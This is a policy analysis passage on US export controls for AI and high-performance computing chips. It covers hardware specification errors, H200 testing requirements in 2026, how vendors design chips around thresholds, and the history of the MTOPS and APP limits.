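The wrong specifications for NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 970, a gaming card launched in September 2014, stood uncorrected for about four months. NVIDIA listed the card with 4 GB of memory at 224 GB/s and 64 ROPs, the units that write finished pixels to memory. In January 2015 owners noticed that games rarely used more than 3.5 GB of the memory, and wrote small tests to find out why. NVIDIA then admitted that the card had 56 ROPs and less cache than listed, and that the first 3.5 GB of its memory ran at up to 196 GB/s and the last 0.5 GB at 28 GB/s.

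NVIDIA blamed a misunderstanding between its engineers and its marketing staff. In July 2016 it agreed to settle a class action by paying American buyers $30 a card, about 9% of the launch price. Professional reviewers had used the wrong figures for four months without noticing, because the card was as fast as they expected in most games. A laboratory that tested only the first few gigabytes of memory would also have missed the problem, so the test should fill all of the memory.

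Individual units can also differ from a correct specification. In February 2025, owners of new RTX 5090 and RTX 5070 Ti cards found that some had eight fewer ROPs than specified. NVIDIA said that the defect affected less than 0.5% of these cards, slowed games by about 4% on average and had no effect on AI work. At that rate, a laboratory testing ten cards would have had at most a 5% chance of finding a faulty one.

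Buyers exposed both errors because they had received less than they paid for, but a buyer of an understated chip would have no reason to complain. For the H200, American customers partly fill this gap because they own many of them and know how fast they are. According to BIS's summary, the January rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so the laboratory can also buy an ordinary one and compare. The laboratory test therefore applies to chips whose figures are already well known. Nobody has to test a chip made only for China that stays below the licensing tiers, such as the H20 as NVIDIA first sold it, although a wrong figure would be harder to spot in such a chip.

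### Were the H200s of 2026 tested?

Neither BIS nor NVIDIA appears to have named the laboratory or published a certificate or test result. The licences did require inspection in the United States. NVIDIA obtained the first in February, also subject to a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). If everyone followed the rule, a laboratory tested samples from every shipment, but there is no public evidence of whether this happened.

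There have been few shipments to test. The day before NVIDIA announced the licence, a Commerce Department official told Congress that the company had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status. NVIDIA (2026) reported that shipments of this chip family to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

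ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's licensed allowance at up to 100,000. By November, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed chips of this family to China.

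Stanciuc also relayed a report by The Information that Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 exports, in some cases over the objections of other departments. The report concerns licences rather than tests, but BIS is also the only body that receives the certificates and can drop a bad laboratory, so it decides how strict the testing is.

### Cost, delay and conflicts of interest

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the test adds a stop on the way to China. In December 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Chips to Undergo US Security Review Before Export to China* reported that the chips would probably go from Taiwan to the United States for inspection and then on to China, and it questioned how effective the review would be. BIS published no estimate of what this would cost. It estimated that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours a year for about 100 more applications, which can't include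 any laboratory work.

Testing is probably cheap. If a laboratory charged $200,000 to examine a shipment of 10,000 chips, the cost would be $20 a chip, on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars and carries a 25% duty. Delay is a more reasonable worry, because data centre builders want their chips on a particular date, and a careful examination of a new model could take weeks. Later batches of the same model should take much less time. Beijing, rather than testing, seems to have caused the long waits of 2026. Stanciuc reported that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was holding back approvals, and those chips should already have been tested.

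Chinese buyers may also worry that chips are tampered with while they are in America. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected security weaknesses in the H20. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that tighter compliance conditions raise counterintelligence concerns and can push a country towards its own chips. Testing only a sample would help a little, because most of each batch could stay sealed.

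The conflict of interest is the hardest objection to answer. The exporter picks the laboratory and presumably pays it, so a laboratory that fails a shipment may not get the next one. The ban on financial stakes doesn't remove that incentive. The government also benefits when chips pass, because it collects a quarter of the value of each one that does. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the testing as both an independent check and a plausible way around the constitutional ban on export taxes, because chips that enter the country for testing can be charged an import tariff. Tang and Tran see the detour through the United States as serving the tariff. If that is the real purpose, the policy can achieve it without rigorous testing.

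CNAS calls the rule's safeguards as a whole almost entirely unenforceable. McGuire argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Commerce Department could hardly ever prove an exporter's certification knowingly false. Both are mainly discussing promises about American supply and about who will use the chips in China, and they are probably right about those. The hardware figures are easier to check, because BIS can buy an H200, send it to a second laboratory and compare the results. If the first laboratory had certified a false figure, every chip it passed would be evidence of that.

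BIS would get more honest results by assigning laboratories at random and paying them from a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, in a two-year experiment published in 2013. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit even though the true level was higher. With random assignment, central payment and occasional repeat measurements, the auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

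## Setting the threshold and revising it

Testing can show that a chip is under a limit, but officials still have to choose the limit and move it as chips improve and vendors redesign them. The United States has done this for computers since 1991. In the first 15 years, its limits went out of date mostly because technology changed, and only rarely because a seller tried to get around them.

### The MTOPS limits

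In August 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took each processor's peak rate, multiplied it by a factor for bit length, and combined the results for all the processors in the machine:

factor = 1/3 + bit length / 96

CTP counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit one as two-thirds and a 16-bit one as half. Hawkins and Vuduc see CTP, its successor and TPP as plain counts of operations with corrections that have changed over time.

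In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. China, Russia and India were in the third, where civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military buyers needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined this decision. Officials had relied on a Stanford University study, which predicted that machines of about 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available and impossible to control by 1997. The study assumed that vendors lose track of a model about two years after it goes on open sale, when the first owners replace it. GAO found no empirical evidence for the prediction.

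The limit for civilian buyers in China rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in early 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a rule from the agency that later became BIS, attributed the 2000 increases to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase, so the limit had doubled about every ten months. It rose this fast partly because officials based it on larger and larger machines. They chose 28,000 because they expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and 190,000 because of a server with 32 processors.

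Without these increases, the controls would have covered ordinary office equipment. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, which means many were over the 1996 limit for civilian buyers. This is ageing, in which technology changes until a limit no longer separates the machines it was meant to separate. The remedy is to revise the limit, since penalties or a stricter definition would not help.

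### Clusters, empty slots and a wrong forecast

Customers could also link several uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, though the clusters were harder to run than to build. No vendor had to change or misdescribe anything, so this wasn't vendor gaming. The government limited single machines but was concerned about how much computing a weapons laboratory could assemble. BIS had the same problem with small chips in 2022.

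Upgradeable computers gave sellers more opportunity to get around the threshold. A vendor could ship a machine with one processor and three empty slots, and the government would rate it as shipped, even though the customer could later buy three more uncontrolled processors. A vendor that left slots empty to stay under the limit was designing to the threshold, but vendors sold such machines to everybody because customers like to upgrade. GAO asked the agencies for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded computers this way in violation of the controls, and they had none. GAO recommended that they consider rating computers at their highest upgradeable performance or requiring vendors to block upgrades. According to GAO, the agencies never examined either option.

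The clearest case of sellers improving their position came in 2001, and it involved no change to their computers. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. The President's report to Congress that December justified 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would sell 32-processor servers of about that speed in early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. Others planned theirs for 2003 or later, or had no plans. Commerce officials had not studied foreign availability themselves, explaining that industry had made its case informally.

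GAO did not accuse anyone of lying, and product launches are often delayed. The Commerce Department disagreed with GAO's findings, citing its consultations with other agencies and allied governments and its own market analysis. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that clusters had made the control ineffective anyway. GAO countered with a 2001 analysis in which the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine.

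### Adjusted peak performance

Officials knew by then that the formula was failing. At a meeting in December 1997, government, industry and academic experts found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, and recommended reassessing the measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts were telling GAO that MTOPS was outdated and invalid. It depended almost entirely on clock speed and did not account for how quickly a processor could get data from memory. Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) reported that the Pentagon wanted to replace limits based solely on processing power with restrictions on software. Most experts GAO had consulted thought this would not work, because the government already kept the sensitive military programs secret and anyone could download much of the rest.

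BIS replaced CTP in April 2006, more than five years after GAO's 2000 report. The new measure was adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraFLOPS (WT):

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate for numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. BIS explained in the Federal Register that the weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of supercomputer achieved on real applications. It had rejected formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from vendors. Vendors now publish most of those figures.

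APP also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stop trying to control ordinary clusters. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) compares two systems that use AMD's Opteron processors. In a cluster of four-processor servers on an Ethernet network, only one server counts, so the APP is 0.00624 WT however many servers there are. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed has an APP of 6.39 WT, because Cray links them with its own high-performance network. The limit was 0.75 WT, so a cluster with as many processors as the Cray would have been rated about a thousandth as high and needed no licence. BIS chose 0.75 partly because Chinese organisations had already built clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

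The definition of a vector processor was an obvious target for gaming. It requires at least eight registers that each hold 64 numbers. A designer who shortened the registers to 63 numbers would have cut the chip's rating by two-thirds and lost very little speed, but there is no sign that anybody did this. The guide was also lenient about upgrades that only the manufacturer could switch on. The exporter rated the machine as shipped and recalculated its APP if the manufacturer later increased its speed.

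APP has also become outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the APP limit again, following an agreement among the countries that coordinate these controls. But APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, and raising the limit can't fix that. An AI chip that works only with 16-bit and shorter numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is, so advanced AI chips needed a different metric.

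### Rule, redesign, next rule

Since 2022, vendor gaming has driven revisions to the threshold more than ageing has. The table shows the months from each rule to the first redesigned products, and then to the next tightening of the chip limits.

| Rule | Redesigned products | Next tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | A800 after 1 month, H800 after 5 | After 12 months |
| 17 October 2023 | H20 specifications after less than 1 month, RTX 4090 D after 2 | After 18 months |
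| 9 April 2025 (letters) | RTX 5090 D V2 and RTX 6000D after 4 months | None after almost 20 months |

These figures make vendors look a little faster than they were. NVIDIA had received a letter about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, six weeks before the first rule, and told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production that quarter. The H20's specifications leaked in November 2023, but NVIDIA did not deliver it in quantity until about spring 2024. Even so, NVIDIA could sell the A800 for about 11 months and the H20 for about a year before BIS acted.

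The government was slow by its own standards as well. In October 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said updates would come at least once a year. That December she warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day". The H20 letter came 16 months after that warning.

A vendor can respond in weeks because it usually disables part of an existing chip. BIS will probably always be slower, because it has to notice the new product, work out what the chip can do, agree on a response with other departments and write it down.

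### Ways to shorten the cycle

A fixed yearly review would have brought the 2025 letters forward by about six months. If vendors take one to four months to respond, they would still have 8 to 11 months of sales before each review. Buyers would also know the date in advance and could stockpile before it. In 2023, BIS cited stockpiling as an argument against long delays before its rules take effect.

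A notification band below the limit can help officials learn about sales sooner. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, State, Defense or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. But the band had to move as computers improved. In August 2000 the President raised its floor to 28,000 MTOPS, effective the following February, which eliminated the band because the licence limit was also 28,000 MTOPS.

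The 2023 chip rule also had a notification band, and NVIDIA designed the H20 to fall 1.3% below its lower edge. A vendor will always design to the lowest threshold that matters, so that threshold should be low enough that a chip just below it is much weaker, although officials would then have to read many more notices.

BIS can send a letter to a single company more quickly than it can write a general rule. But the vendor has to know roughly what the letter covers to obey it, so it can design around the limit, as NVIDIA did with the A800 in 2022 and apparently with the RTX 6000D in 2025. Its competitors may not know the limit.

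A limit indexed to chip performance would move automatically. In 2000, Sandia National Laboratories suggested that officials identify newly mass-produced processors every six months and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's performance. For AI chips, a government could set the limit at, say, 10% of the best American chip's TPP. The limit would have been about 1,600 after the H100's release and 5,600 after the B300's.

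Indexing the limit would keep it from becoming outdated, but vendors would control the index. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic alone would have raised the limit from 3,600 to 5,600. Vendors could also still design chips to the resulting limit. An official told GAO that indexing to sales was also flawed in principle, because the limit would not be based on national security.

Whether a limit should rise depends on the goal of the policy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" instead of trying, as before, to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A fixed limit serves that goal even as it falls further behind the newest chips each year. It stops being useful when Chinese companies can make equivalent chips in quantity, because it then costs American vendors sales and denies China very little.

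Banning products by name is the simplest approach, but a vendor can soon replace a banned card with a nearly identical one, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090 D.

### Requiring chips to be on sale already

In its summary of the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered individual licence review only for chips that were "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". This blocks designing to the threshold better than anything else BIS has tried, because vendors need to know a limit before they can design a chip to fit it, and chips released after BIS published these limits do not qualify. If BIS had attached the same condition to its October 2022 rule, the A800 and H800 would not have qualified. Chinese buyers would have been left with older or smaller chips, such as the V100 of 2017.

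A vendor could get around the condition only by learning the limits early, which is a real possibility when officials consult the industry before writing them. A rolling version could require a chip to have been on sale in the United States for a year. Sandia proposed something similar in 2000. A company would have had to make perhaps 100 or 500 American sales of a computer before exporting it to the riskier countries, to show that it was an ordinary commercial product. A vendor could easily reach a number that small by selling to a friendly customer. The January 2026 cap, which limits Chinese sales to half of American shipments, is much harder to satisfy that way.

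The condition excludes a chip that went on sale in February 2026 even if it is weaker than the H200, unless it is weak enough to need no licence. A start-up with no product on sale in January gains nothing from the condition, while NVIDIA and AMD keep a market for their old chips. To serve that market, they have to continue ordering silicon and HBM for outdated products, and Chinese customers have to run chips that use more electricity for the same work.

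It is also unclear whether the condition is law. BIS put it in the summary but left it out of the amended regulations, which require only that the chip be under both limits and that the exporter supply the certifications. An exporter could therefore argue that a chip launched in 2027 qualifies. BIS could still refuse the licence, because it decides each application individually, but a vendor might think it worth trying. BIS could settle this by adding the condition to the regulations.

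### Why 21,000 and 6,500

BIS gave no technical reason for choosing a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Most likely, it looked at the chips it meant to allow and rounded up. The limits are about 1% and 8% above the MI325X's figures, respectively. The August 2000 limit for computers was also 8% above the machine that officials had in mind.

If BIS had wanted to allow only the H200, limits of 16,000 and 5,000 would have been enough. Including AMD's chip raised both by about 30%. When President Trump announced the H200 decision in December 2025, he said AMD and Intel would get the same treatment. It would also be hard to defend a rule that let one American company sell to China and shut out its main rival. But Intel's Gaudi 3, which has slower memory than the H200, has a rated TPP of over 29,000, well above the limit.

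The TPP limit does exclude the B30A, a chip NVIDIA was reportedly planning for China. Press reports in August 2025 said it would have half the B300's computing power. Half a B300 would have a TPP of about 28,000, which is over the limit, and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, which is within the limit for memory.

Fitting a limit to existing chips lets officials see exactly what they are permitting, which they could not do in October 2023. But a limit set this way doesn't reflect any judgement about what a buyer could do with the chips. In 2002 Defense Department officials told GAO that the market and the government's ability to control exports, not military uses, had determined the 190,000 MTOPS limit. Yet computers at or below that level met 98% of the department's own computing needs.

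### The gap the limits leave

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured each rule by comparing the TPP of the best NVIDIA data-centre chip with that of the best one China could buy. Under the 2023 limits, which were still in force in 2025, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Allowing the H200 cut the TPP gap to 3.54 times and the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16 to 2.57 times. They calculated the same TPP gap for the October 2022 rule, because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP.

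The gap looks different by other measures. In 8-bit arithmetic, it fell from about 15 times to 2.3 times. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, the B300 has only about twice the H20's figure and 1.7 times the H200's. Their comparison covers only NVIDIA, and including the MI325X would reduce the TPP gap to about 2.7 times. They also assume that no company outside US control sells a comparable chip, yet they describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C. They put Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of NVIDIA's in 2025.

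If the limits stay fixed, the gap will grow again. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have gained about 62% a year in dense 16-bit performance, and at that rate the gap would return to 23.6 in just under four years. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that gaps like this last, citing Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. The comparison is reasonable for the long run but is little help in predicting the next three years, which may be what American officials care about most.

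### Bright lines or official judgement

The argument for a bright line, a published number that applies to everybody, is partly about fairness. An exporter can classify its products without asking, and a small company gets the same answer as NVIDIA. Designing to a published limit is legal, and arguably to be expected. The H20 met every published limit when the April 2025 letter arrived, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge. A company that has to plan its products years ahead can fairly object to being treated this way.

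The table above supports giving officials discretion. A vendor that knows the threshold needs a few months at most to adapt to it, while BIS has needed at least a year to revise it. If officials can refuse a chip that meets every numerical limit, the vendor has to consider whether the chip is worth developing.

But discretion attracts lobbying. Press reports linked the 2025 reversal on H20 licences to trade talks, and The Information reported that the head of BIS pushed staff to approve H200 exports. Critics who want strict controls have as much reason as vendors to be wary of decisions that depend on who is in office.

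Numerical thresholds don't prevent lobbying. The process that produced the 190,000 MTOPS limit began with an industry letter. But companies lobby over a threshold mainly when it is being revised, and outsiders can see that happen, whereas under case-by-case licensing they can lobby over hundreds of decisions that BIS generally has to keep confidential by law.

The January 2026 rule combines published limits with officials' judgement, since officials can still refuse a chip that is under both limits. This is sensible because the vendor can't treat the limits as a guarantee of approval. However, the rule has no outside check on how officials use their judgement.

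Under the 1997 law, the President had to report to Congress before raising the limit for computers, covering foreign availability, every significant military use and the effect on national security. A related law required GAO to assess each change. The reports were poor, and one in 2000 covered 22 military applications when a government-sponsored study had listed 172. But the President had to name the companies that would supposedly flood the market with servers, so GAO could check the claim with them. Congress could require the same reports and assessments for AI chips, for changes in licensing policy as well as in the numerical limits. It would have to let BIS tighten a limit before reporting, or buyers would stockpile during the waiting period.
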